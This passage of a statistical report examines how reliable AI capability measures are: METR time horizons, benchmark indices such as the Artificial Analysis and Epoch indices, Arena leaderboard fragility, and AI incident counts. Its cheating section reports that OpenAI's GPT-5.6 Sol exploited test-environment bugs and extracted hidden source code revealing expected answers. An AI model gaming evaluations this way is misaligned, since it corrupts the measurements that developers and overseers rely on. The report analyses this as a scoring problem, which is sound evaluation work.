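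METR also used SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate", which estimates the effect of the existing noise by adding more of it:

1. Estimate the noise already in the data. METR assumed that errors in the logarithm of task length have a standard deviation of 0.78/√n for tasks with n successful human attempts, and 1.05 for tasks with only an estimate.
2. Add random errors with λ times that variance, create 200 altered datasets for each value of λ, and refit the curve to each one.
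3. Describe the ratio of the altered horizon to the original one by the formula exp(kλ), and find the k that fits best.
4. Set λ to −1, which corresponds to removing the original noise, and multiply the original horizon by exp(−k).

For Opus 4.6, the result was 7 hours 38 minutes, 36% below the standard estimate. That corresponds to a k of about 0.45, so doubling the variance of the noise lengthened the horizon by about 56% on average, but in individual simulations it sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the horizon. The last step also extrapolates a trend beyond the data. METR concluded that correcting for noise might lower the best systems' 50% horizons by about 30%, but it couldn't rule out a reduction of anywhere from 0 to 60%.

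Four different curves put Opus 4.6's time horizon between about 8 hours 20 minutes and 12 hours before the correction, and between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes after it. The closer agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because all four corrected figures rely on the same assumptions about the noise.

Accounting for failed human attempts raises the estimate instead. METR averages only successful attempts, but when someone gives up after six hours, that is evidence that the task takes longer. METR leaves these attempts out because people often failed for irrelevant reasons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that taking them into account raises horizons by 28–47%. This re-analysis is pseudonymous, and AI wrote practically all of its code. It also carried the uncertainty in human times through to the horizons, which widened their intervals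 by 14%. But a systematic error in human times as large as the spread between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

### Which tasks are in the suite

METR's March note describes the choice of tasks as a bigger source of uncertainty than any of these analysis choices. The bootstrap intervals include this uncertainty, which is often a factor of 2 in both directions.

A few tasks can greatly change a system's estimated horizon. Opus 4.6's horizon is much shorter on private tasks alone, whereas leaving out the public tasks generally changed other systems' 50% horizons by only 5–10%. Five public tasks account for most of Opus 4.6's drop. They make up RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. On four of them, Opus 4.6 passed between 86% and 100% of attempts, while its predecessor, Opus 4.5, passed between 0% and 50%. METR thinks the high scores are legitimate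 because these tasks involve optimisation, and Opus 4.6 seems to be particularly good at optimisation in general.

*How to game the METR plot* pointed out in December 2025 that the original suite had only 14 tasks lasting between one and four hours, the range in which the best systems' horizons fell that year. Many tasks of about that length were cybersecurity contests or machine-learning exercises, areas in which AI developers were already working to improve their models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed about 60% of the tasks lasting one to two hours but none of the six lasting two to four hours, and METR's curve gave it a horizon of 59 minutes. A developer that trained its model on a few similar contests could raise the model's horizon considerably without making it much better at other software work.

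In January, METR enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The upper limit of the interval for Opus 4.5's horizon fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%.

METR concludes in its March note that reasonable alternative statistical models generally give time horizons inside the confidence intervals. For Opus 4.6, each change made alone keeps the estimate inside the interval, but some combinations move it to the edge.

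| Analysis of Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard curve, all tasks | 11 h 59 min |
| Same steepness for all systems | about 8 h 20 min |
| Corrected for noise in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, corrected for noise | 5 h 20 min |
| Private tasks only, corrected for noise, success capped at 99.5% | 5 h 9 min |

The lowest figure is just below the interval's lower limit of 5.3 hours. METR tested only some combinations, whereas a multiverse analysis runs all the reasonable ones. Most of METR's alternatives shorten the 50% horizon. If those alternatives are reasonable, the true value is more likely to be in the lower part of the interval than the published estimate suggests, although the failed human attempts are a reason for caution.

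### Cheating

How METR scored cheating made a much larger difference to its time horizon estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 (METR, 2026). METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software.

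| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

Counting the attempts as failures assumes that Sol could not have completed those tasks honestly, so 11.3 hours is a cautious estimate. Counting them as successes credits Sol with skills it may not have used. Discarding them left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

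The two higher figures lie far outside the standard interval of 5 to 40 hours. The bootstrap can't account for uncertainty about the scoring rule, because METR applies the same rule to every redrawn sample. Both figures are also above 16 hours, and METR's results page had warned since May that the suite's measurements were unreliable beyond that point.

METR considered none of the three figures robust. It used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, to judge that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art. That is a sensible way to assess one AI system, but an evaluation whose interpretation relies on the trend can't also be evidence that the trend is continuing.

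### The 80% horizon

A 50% chance of success is too low for many uses, so METR also publishes an 80% horizon, though its January piece describes this horizon as "kind of an afterthought". It comes from the same two-parameter curve, which cannot fit easy and hard tasks separately. As a result, the piece explains, a system that gets better at tasks it usually fails can end up with a shorter 80% horizon.

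Tasks of the same length also vary greatly in how hard they are for AI. According to METR, on tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always passed about a third, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest. An 80% horizon could therefore mean the length at which a system has an 80% chance on a task of typical difficulty, or the length at which its average success over all tasks is 80%. At 50%, the two definitions agree because unusually easy and hard tasks balance out. At 80%, an easy task can raise the chance by at most 20 points, while a hard one can lower it by up to 80, so the average over all tasks gives a shorter horizon.

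In early 2026, an outside analyst separated the two definitions with a Bayesian model in which every task has its own difficulty. The analyst estimated that a task one standard deviation harder than usual for its length was as hard as a task 4.7 times as long. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 80% horizon was about 21 minutes for a typical task but 0.8 minutes averaged over all tasks. METR's published figure was about 15 minutes. The analyst argued that users need the average over all tasks, because they don't know in advance whether a task is unusually hard.

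A statistician who works with METR agreed with that definition, but the statistician's own Bayesian model had given recent systems 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. The analyst's numbers were very different, probably because the analyst's model included tasks with only estimated human times and so treated errors in those estimates as real differences in difficulty, while the statistician calculated horizons only from tasks with measured times. METR's alternative curves and its noise correction also mostly lengthened the 80% horizon, so the published figures are probably too short. But few long tasks have measured times, so it is hard to tell how much of the variation in difficulty is real.

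### The growth rate

In its January piece on the limits of time horizons, METR argues that the long-run growth rate was always the most important result, rather than any one system's horizon. Horizons have grown from seconds to hours, so a twofold error in one of them barely changes the slope of the trend on a logarithmic scale.

Several checks support this. In the discussion of *How to game the METR plot*, a METR employee replaced the logistic curve with a crude straight-line fit and still found exponential growth. Another commenter used local regression, which assumes no overall shape, and got a similar trend with wider intervals. In ErnestScribbler's re-analysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The change is small because the horizon doubled about seven and a half times between GPT-4 (4 minutes) and Opus 4.6 (12 hours). As a rough calculation, if the noise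 correction cuts Opus 4.6's horizon by 36% and leaves GPT-4's unchanged, it removes 0.64 of a doubling, which lengthens the doubling time by about 9%.

The choice of start date has a much larger effect, as METR's January estimates show. METR calculated them before it fixed the regularisation mistake.

| Systems released since | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
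| 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

If a 12-hour horizon grew at these rates for a year, it would reach about 44, 83 or 206 hours. The difference remained after the fix. Poleg gives a doubling time of about 188 days for the whole period and 129 days since 2023, based on METR's results file with data up to April 2026.

A later start date makes sense if progress really has sped up, but it leaves fewer systems to estimate the rate from and gives more weight to the newest ones, whose horizons are the least certain. Lee points out that METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was twice its estimate for GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, and that the apparent acceleration could be a statistical artefact.

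The task suite can also affect the growth rate. When METR enlarged the suite in January, estimates for older systems fell and those for newer systems rose, so the doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 to 131 days. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

Errors in human times can also distort the growth rate if they vary with task length. Tom Cunningham of METR points out that most of the longer tasks have no measured times, so a systematic error in their estimated lengths could make the acceleration in 2025 look larger or smaller than it was. The public data can't show whether METR assigned stronger people to harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler points out that if it did, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short compared with those for easy tasks.

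The flat region that Nguyen and Fithian found may also explain some of the acceleration. Systems whose horizons passed through the range from 2 to 30 minutes during 2024 needed only a modest improvement for a large jump in horizon. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that growth is exponential.

The outside analyst who questioned the 80% horizons also tested whether the data could determine the shape of the growth. Four curves fitted about equally well, but their forecasts diverged widely: exponential growth, two kinds of faster-than-exponential growth, and growth that eventually levels off. A researcher who co-wrote the original METR paper replied that data going back to GPT-2 in 2019 would probably count against some of the curves. The analyst then added the older data, and the four still fitted about equally well.

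METR had reported that an exponential trend fitted the 2019–2025 data much better than a linear or hyperbolic one. This is consistent with the analyst's result, because the linear and hyperbolic trends differ more from an exponential over that period than the analyst's four paths differ from each other. The data rule out a constant gain in hours per year, but they don't show whether the doubling time will stay the same.

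The longer tasks in METR's November 2026 update should make the upper end of the curve less dependent on assumptions. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report by The Information that recent systems such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months. That doubling time, about 110 days, falls between the January estimates for start dates of 2023 and 2024. Longer tasks are also more expensive to time, so the human times remain a possible weak point. Kinniment and colleagues cover difficulty estimates and human baselines in one appendix of the update and diagnostics for the time horizon in another. In October, Nguyen and Fithian had recommended reading time horizons alongside diagnostic plots, especially as benchmarks expand to longer tasks.

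## How much do combined benchmark indices depend on weights and on the choice of tests?

METR's time horizon comes from one suite of tasks, mostly in software. Capability indices cover more subjects by combining separate benchmarks in areas such as coding, science and office work. Their makers have to decide how much each benchmark counts, even though benchmarks differ in difficulty, scoring and which AI models have been tested on them. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average of test scores. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses a statistical model to estimate a single underlying ability from all the scores.

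### A weighted average

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs each model on the same tests and calculates

index = Σ w × s

where s is the score on a test, from 0 to 100, and the weights w add up to 1. In version 5.0.1, from November 2026, Artificial Analysis uses nine tests in four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general), each worth 25%. On his website, Sebastian Raschka gives the example of Mistral Large 4, which scored 40.6, 18.9, 13.0 and 31.7 in the four categories and 26.0 overall.

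Some test scores have to be converted to a common scale before they can be combined, and this conversion, called normalisation, can change a test's influence as much as its weight does. In AA-Briefcase, a test built around multi-week office projects, AI judges compare pairs of submissions. Artificial Analysis turns the results into Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the difference between two ratings predicts who will win. It then converts each rating to a score between 0 and 1 with the formula (Elo − 500)/2000, so an Elo of 1,000 becomes 25%. Because AA-Briefcase has a weight of 15%, another 100 Elo points add 0.75 points to the index. If the company had divided by 1,000 instead of 2,000, the same 100 Elo points would add 1.5 points.

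Even when two tests both use percentages and have equal weight, one can influence an index more than the other. Suppose each has a weight of 10%. If the leading AI models all score between 88% and 92% on the first test, it can separate them by at most 0.4 index points. If they score between 20% and 60% on the second, it can separate them by up to 4 points. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, warn that such differences in scale can let a single task dominate an average.

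### How a ranking reverses

A small change in weights can reverse a close ranking, as in this invented example:

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Average with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 50 | 40 | 60.0 |
| Model B | 60 | 60 | 58 | 59.3 |

If test 1 has weight w and the other two tests share the rest equally, model A's index is 90w + 45(1 − w), or 45 + 45w, and model B's is 60w + 59(1 − w), or 59 + w. Model A leads only if w is above 14/44, or about 31.8%. Equal weights give test 1 a weight of 33.3%, so a reduction of less than two percentage points is enough to put B ahead.

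Other routine choices have the same effect. If the index's maker splits test 2 into two similar tests and counts each separately, the weight of test 1 falls to 25% and B leads 59.5 to 57.5. With equal weights but a geometric mean, which penalises low scores more heavily, B leads 59.3 to 56.5.

The right weights depend on what the index is for, so test results can't determine them. Artificial Analysis also publishes indices for single professions, weighting each capability by how often it appears in that profession's work. AA-Briefcase makes up 30% of the finance and accounting index, twice its weight in the general index. Someone choosing an AI model for one kind of work may find such an index, or the separate test scores, more useful than the general ranking.

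### Changes between versions

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 61 on one version of the general index and 53 on version 4.3. The scores differ because Artificial Analysis changed the tests, not because Astra became less capable. Versions 4.2 and 4.3, both introduced in September 2026, gave 40% of the weight to tests that were new to the index. Replacing 40% of an index with tests on which an AI model scores 20 points lower would reduce its total by 8 points.

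Version 5.0 followed in October and changed the tests behind half of the weight:

| Test | What it covers | Version 4.3 | Version 5.0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | office projects | 15% | 15% |
| GDPval-AA | professional work | 10% | – |
| AutomationBench-AA | workflows across business software | 5% | 5% |
| GDP.pdf | long professional documents | 10% | 5% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | tasks at a command line | 10% | 10% |
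| SciCode | scientific programming | 10% | – |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | changes to open-source software | – | 15% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | scientific tasks at a command line | – | 15% |
| CritPt | physics problems | 10% | 10% (harder set) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | expert-level questions | 10% | 10% (Diamond set) |
| AA-LCR | reasoning over long texts | 5% | – |
| AA-Omniscience | factual recall and false answers | 15% | 15% |

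Scoring can change even when a test keeps its name. In version 4.2, Artificial Analysis raised SciCode's time limit from 60 to 300 seconds because correct programs that ran slowly were failing under the old limit. Earlier, in August, it replaced the AI models that grade answers on three other tests.

The company has good reasons for these revisions. It wants to bring the index closer to real work, avoid tests on which most AI models already score near the top, and make gaming harder. Version 4.3, for example, raised the weight of tests with private tasks or answers from 40% to 45%. But a fair comparison between models needs scores from the same version. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 led version 4.0 in January with 51 points, and Astra shared the lead on version 4.3 in September with 53. The 2-point difference doesn't measure eight months' progress, because the models were scored on different tests.

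### A latent-ability model

The Epoch Capabilities Index is less affected when its makers add harder tests, because it estimates how hard each test is. Its publisher, Epoch AI, is a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a paper that Google DeepMind funded, set out the method:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

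C_m is the capability of AI model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. On a benchmark with a steep slope, scores rise from low to high over a narrow range of capability, so models soon score near the top as they improve. Epoch AI notes that benchmarks with shallower curves can distinguish models over a wider range. The curve has the same S-shape as METR's, but Epoch estimates difficulty from the scores instead of measuring how long humans take to do the tasks.

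Ho and colleagues choose the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimise the sum of squared differences between predicted and actual scores, plus a small penalty on large values. The scores alone don't determine a unique solution, because adding 1 to every capability and difficulty leaves all predictions unchanged, and so does doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope. Ho and colleagues therefore set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a 2019 language test, to 0 and its slope to 1.

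Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes the published index's scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 at medium effort scores 150. Epoch planned to keep those two values roughly fixed as it added benchmarks. A score of 140 is halfway between the two models, but zero has no special meaning, so a score of 150 doesn't indicate twice the capability of a score of 75.

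#### Missing scores

Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible combinations. They dropped models with three or fewer scores and fitted the curves without filling in missing scores. Models tested on several benchmarks make it possible to compare models that have no benchmark in common.

For example, suppose model X scores 80% on an easy benchmark and 40% on a medium one, while model Y scores 60% on the medium benchmark and 20% on a hard one. X has the higher average, 60% against 40%, but Y did better on the only benchmark they share. If all slopes equal 1, the formula puts Y's capability 0.8 units above X's, and Y's low score on the hard benchmark raises the estimate of that benchmark's difficulty.

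Missing scores can still bias the result if developers publish only their models' flattering ones, because the missing scores would then have been lower than the curves predict. Ho and colleagues tested for this by comparing capabilities estimated from benchmarks on which major developers had reported results with capabilities estimated from other recent benchmarks. The first estimates were higher by 0.12 units, or roughly a fifth of a year's progress. Random divisions of the benchmarks produced differences that large fairly often, so the result was not statistically significant. But the comparison included only 19 benchmarks, so the test could easily have missed a real bias of that size.

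#### Implicit weights

The curve in this method determines how much weight each benchmark gets, without anyone assigning weights. A small change in a model's score on one benchmark moves its estimated capability in proportion to α × s × (1 − s), where α is the benchmark's slope and s is the predicted score as a fraction. A benchmark on which the model scores 95% has only about a fifth as much influence as one with the same slope on which it scores 50%. This is sensible, since a test that is almost too easy gives little information about ability. As a result, a benchmark can count heavily for one AI model and hardly at all for another.

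The method is also less reliable for new benchmarks because most AI models score near zero on them at first, where the curve is nearly flat. Ho and colleagues think it probably overestimates the difficulty of these benchmarks.

#### Intervals and new editions

The paper's error bars show how far one AI model's capability can move from its best-fit value before the total squared error rises by 5%. They indicate how tightly the data constrain an estimate, but they are not 95% intervals and have no stated probability of containing the true value. Epoch AI gives 90% confidence intervals for the published index. OpenAI's o3 scored 147.1, with an interval from 145.3 to 148.5, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 144.6, with an interval from 142.6 to 147.3. The best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so o3's interval is as wide as nearly three months of progress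 at that rate.

New scores and benchmarks can change the estimates for old AI models too. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists OpenAI's o1 at 142.3, while a later table lists it at 142.7. This 0.4-point revision is much smaller than the width of o1's interval, which runs from 140.9 to 143.7. Subtracting one model's score in an old table from another's in a new one would still be a mistake, especially when the models are less than a point apart.

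### One ability or several?

Epoch's formula assumes that one number can describe an AI model's capability. If so, a model that is better at coding should also be better at mathematics and at understanding images, apart from chance deviations.

The data partly support this. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula explained an average of 81% of the variation. Capability scores also predicted METR's time horizons well. Ho and colleagues fitted a line to about 60% of the AI models with known horizons and tested it on the rest, where it explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks with enough data.

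But some deviations from the predicted scores follow a pattern within model families. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which asks where photographs were taken. Gemini models tended to do the reverse. A separate analysis by Epoch AI found a second component in the scores, which it named "Claudiness" and which corresponds to strong coding combined with weak vision and mathematics. Epoch now publishes separate indices for software engineering and mathematics alongside its general 41-benchmark index.

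Missing scores become a bigger problem if AI models have several abilities. A model that specializes in coding and has mostly taken coding benchmarks gets a higher general score than it would if it had taken more vision tests. More coding benchmarks wouldn't correct the error and could make the score look more certain.

The reason is the same as for grouped questions. Scores on different benchmarks should be correlated, because capable AI models do well on most of them. But error bars are too narrow if they ignore correlation that remains after accounting for general ability, such as when a model does unexpectedly well on every coding test. The models in the paper had about seven scores each on average. If the remaining deviations have a correlation of 0.3, seven benchmarks provide only as much information as 2.5 independent ones, and the error bar should be 1.7 times as wide as one that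 assumes independence.

Least squares treats every score as separate evidence, so the paper's error bars don't account for this. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves practically doubles its weight without adding any data. They suggest working with individual questions instead of benchmark averages, but question-level results aren't available for many benchmarks.

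### What happens when tests change or disappear

Ho and colleagues also refitted their model 100 times, randomly removing some benchmarks each time. The best AI models' capabilities grew by a median of 0.54 units a year, close to the 0.55 in the main analysis, and 95% of the results were between 0.43 and 0.64. Including data from before 2023 changed the growth rate more, lowering it to 0.42. Changing the reference benchmark made little difference, and a straight line with limits at 0% and 100% predicted scores about as well as the S-shaped curve.

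These checks are good evidence that the growth rate doesn't depend on a few benchmarks. They are less informative about the ranking of models with similar scores, which can change while the overall trend stays the same. Randomly removing benchmarks also can't correct a bias in the whole collection, which Ho and colleagues think favours mathematics and reasoning.

Zhang and Hardt studied rankings directly, using seven benchmarks that average scores and eleven that combine rankings from separate tasks. They compared these benchmarks to elections, with tasks as voters and AI models as candidates. Arrow's impossibility theorem, a result from the theory of voting, applies to the benchmarks that combine rankings. It states that no rule can always satisfy three reasonable conditions:

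- If every task ranks X above Y, the overall ranking does too.
- No single task determines the overall ranking.
- The order of X and Y depends only on how the tasks rank those two.

Many such benchmarks count how often each AI model beats the others, which violates the third condition. In Zhang and Hardt's example, models X and Y tie with 10 wins each over nine tasks. Adding a fourth model gives X 6 more wins and Y 9 more, so Y leads by 19 to 16, although X and Y keep the same relative order on every task. (The paper prints 17 for X, but its rankings give 16.)

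Averages avoid this problem but are sensitive to scale. In one experiment, Zhang and Hardt replace some of a task's correct answers with random ones, which shrinks the gaps between AI models without changing their expected order. In the earlier example of models A and B, randomizing 7% of the correct answers on test 1 would cut A's lead on it from 30 points to just under 28 and put B ahead overall.

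For each benchmark, Zhang and Hardt measured how much its tasks disagreed about the ranking of AI models and how far such irrelevant changes could move models up or down. The benchmarks whose tasks disagreed most were also the least stable. Stability alone is not a sign of quality, because a benchmark made of ten copies of one task would be perfectly stable but no more informative than that task. Zhang and Hardt looked for the most disruptive changes, so typical changes would move rankings less.

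### Removing a few votes

Chatbot Arena (since renamed Arena, according to The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*) ranks AI models by public vote. Users see two anonymous answers to their question and choose the better one. The ranking uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that model i beats model j is σ(θ_i − θ_j). Here θ is each model's strength, and σ is the same S-shaped curve that Epoch uses, with an opponent in place of a benchmark.

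In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader. Checking every possible set would take far too long, so they estimated each vote's influence on the gap between two AI models, removed the most influential votes and recalculated the ranking exactly. The method can miss a smaller set, but the recalculation confirms every reversal it reports.

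| Data | Judges | Removed to change the leader | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | people | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | – | 17 of 109,892 | 0.016% |
| Chatbot Arena | AI models | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | people | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | people | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | people | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | AI models | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
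| MT-bench | people | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

On Chatbot Arena, removing two votes made two versions of GPT-4 swap places at the top. In both votes, one of these versions had lost to a much weaker model, ranked 43rd or 45th. Such upsets strongly affect the ranking because they are very unlikely under the Bradley–Terry model, just as failures on easy tasks strongly affect METR's curve.

The result is less damning than the percentage makes it seem. Huang and colleagues chose the two votes because removing them would change the leader, and losing two votes at random would be very unlikely to do so. They also used historical data, not the live leaderboard. The reversal does show that the two versions of GPT-4 were practically tied, so presenting one as the winner was misleading. The basketball data show that close rankings can be just as fragile outside AI.

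Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench is more robust because it uses expert judges and 80 carefully designed questions. It also covers only six AI models, so its top two may be further apart. The researchers recommend that leaderboards run this check before publishing a ranking, ask voters how confident they are, and filter out questions that don't distinguish between models.

Leaderboards may also leave out results before anyone calculates a ranking. According to The Decoder, a separate 2025 study accused LMArena (then the name of Chatbot Arena's operator) of favouring large developers through opaque practices, and LMArena disputed the study. In Huang and colleagues' summary, one of the study's complaints was that large developers could test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. If developers did this, the published scores would be too high on average,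 because the best of several noisy results is usually partly due to luck. A check that removes published votes can't detect this, since the unfavourable results were never in the data.

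## What can incident counts show when reporting is incomplete?

Incident data has a bigger gap than benchmark data because nobody knows how many times AI systems have caused harm, whereas a benchmark's makers know how many questions they asked. Most of the public record comes from news reports, so a yearly total depends on journalists and database editors as well as on how AI systems behave.

### How two databases count

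The AI Incident Database (AIID) relies on volunteers and human editors. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played an important role. Editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. A voice-cloning scam counts as near harm if a bank employee stops the transfer at the last moment. A chatbot error that stays inside a test normally doesn't count.

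Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article. Editors attach later articles, lawsuits and official findings about the same event to the existing incident. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the database had received 5,866 submissions by spring 2026, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. Most contributors submit articles they happen to come across.

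The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an automated database called the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM). The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* says that language models sort about 1,000 clusters of AI-related news articles a day into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. An incident must have led to harm, while a hazard could plausibly have done so. The interrupted bank transfer would therefore be an incident in the AIID but probably a hazard in the AIM. Another language model compares each new event with the ten most similar ones already in the database to merge duplicates. The AIM adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles will probably appear as separate events.

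The AIID recorded far fewer incidents than the AIM. It recorded 362 in all of 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), while the AIM averaged 326 a month in the six months to January 2026.

Duplicates account for some of that difference. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AIM for US cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025, an almost tenfold increase. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. Duplicates may be less common on subjects that attract fewer lawsuits and follow-up stories.

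### What a rising count can mean

If N incidents happen and a share r of them reaches the database, the expected count is:

count = N × r

Suppose the count of reported incidents rises from 100 to 150 while the share of incidents reported rises from 20% to 30%. The true number is 500 in both years. The count is the true number multiplied by the reported share, so the count alone can't show which of them changed.

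Small improvements in reporting can raise incident counts substantially because an incident has to pass several stages to be counted. Mengesha and colleagues list six: someone detects the harm, attributes it to AI, records it and reports it, and then the database picks up the report and accepts it as within its scope. If 70% of the incidents that reach each stage pass it, 12% enter the database. If 75% pass, 18% do, and the count rises by half with no change in harm.

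The AIID's count rose by 55% between 2024 and 2025, from 233 to 362. TIME attributes part of the rise in recent years to greater media attention. The editors' own searches also affect the count. The database added 109 records between February and April 2026, while an editor was searching news sources in the Balkans and southeastern Europe for missed incidents (AI Incident Database, 2026). The next batch contained a cluster from Kosovo, and the AI Incident Database cautioned readers against treating such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

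But the share of incidents that get reported may also be falling. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which compares an index of incidents with AI usage, argues that each incident gets less coverage as AI becomes routine, and that this effect probably far outweighs the extra attention. If so, actual harm has grown faster than the count. The paper also finds that reported incidents have fallen relative to usage, but growing under-reporting would explain some of that decline.

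Other evidence doesn't settle the matter. In a survey of business leaders by Stanford HAI and McKinsey, the share of organisations reporting AI incidents was 8% in both 2024 and 2025. Among those organisations, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. The survey doesn't depend on press coverage, but it excludes China and would miss most harm to private individuals. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, which could just mean that there is more news about AI products. Its *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) tracks 14 themes in the same way, so a theme's share may fall because it gets less attention, even if it is no less harmful.

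Comparisons between companies have the same weakness. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) linked 1,901 incidents to companies and found more for OpenAI than for any company registered with the US securities regulator except Alphabet. It acknowledges that databases built from media reports overrepresent large, English-speaking AI companies.

Data on cyberattacks, which some risk models use as inputs, can show opposite trends. Mengesha and colleagues compared data breaches in finance and insurance across two editions of Verizon's yearly report. Confirmed breaches rose from 927 to 1,300 overall, but those at organisations known to have at least 1,000 employees fell from 117 to 50. The researchers attributed the fall to noise and to changes in which organisations contributed data.

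### Incidents per use

Even a complete count doesn't show whether AI systems are becoming more dangerous, because people are also using them more. The missing denominator is exposure, meaning the number of opportunities for harm, such as miles driven or conversations held. With exposure E and harm per use h, the formula becomes:

count = E × h × r

Self-driving vehicles provide some of the best data, because a US regulator requires companies to report certain crashes. Mengesha and colleagues found 537 reports for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025. They estimated that the vehicles drove 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so although the count almost doubled, the rate fell from 9.4 to 5.4 crashes per million miles.

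The mileage is the less reliable part of this calculation. For 2025, the researchers scaled up figures from Waymo, the largest operator, using two estimates of its share of the industry, 49% based on miles and 68% based on crash reports. The second equals its share of miles only if Waymo's vehicles crash as often as everyone else's. The rate fell under either estimate, to about 4.4 crashes per million miles using only the first and about 7.5 using only the second.

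Their estimates for chatbots require more assumptions. They put the number of US conversations in which users sought support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm at 4 million in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The number in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, but the share fell from 60% to 33%. This decline comes entirely from OpenAI's assessment of its own newer models, which the researchers applied to every company's chatbots. They guessed how uncertain each estimate was and ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which gave a 59% probability that use had grown while harm per use had fallen, and a 10% probability that both had grown. The remaining 32% could not be classified.

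### Estimating a rate from few or no events

The gravest kinds of incident may not appear in a database at all. Analysts usually model rare events with a Poisson distribution, which assumes that events happen independently at a constant rate of λ per year. The chance of k events in T years is:

P(k) = (λT)^k × e^(−λT)/k!

A Bayesian estimate of λ also needs a prior. A gamma distribution, written Gamma(a, b), is convenient because k events in T years simply turn it into Gamma(a + k, b + T). The estimated rate is the mean of that new distribution:

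(a + k)/(b + T)

The prior has the same effect as an earlier record of a events in b years.

Suppose there have been no events in three years. A flat prior, Gamma(1, 0), gives an estimate of 0.33 events a year. The Jeffreys prior, designed to give consistent answers whichever scale is used for the rate, corresponds to Gamma(0.5, 0) and gives 0.17. An analyst who expects about one event in ten years might choose Gamma(0.1, 1), which gives 0.1/4, or 0.025. The same data produce estimates from one event every three years to one every forty, a thirteenfold range.

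| Record | Flat prior | Jeffreys prior | Gamma(0.1, 1) | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No events in 3 years | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.025 | 13 |
| No events in 30 years | 0.033 | 0.017 | 0.0032 | 10 |
| 3 events in 3 years | 1.33 | 1.17 | 0.78 | 1.7 |
| 30 events in 30 years | 1.03 | 1.02 | 0.97 | 1.06 |

Thirty years with no events lower all three estimates but leave them tenfold apart, because the numerator is then just the prior's a. The estimates converge only once the number of events is much larger than a and the number of years is much larger than b.

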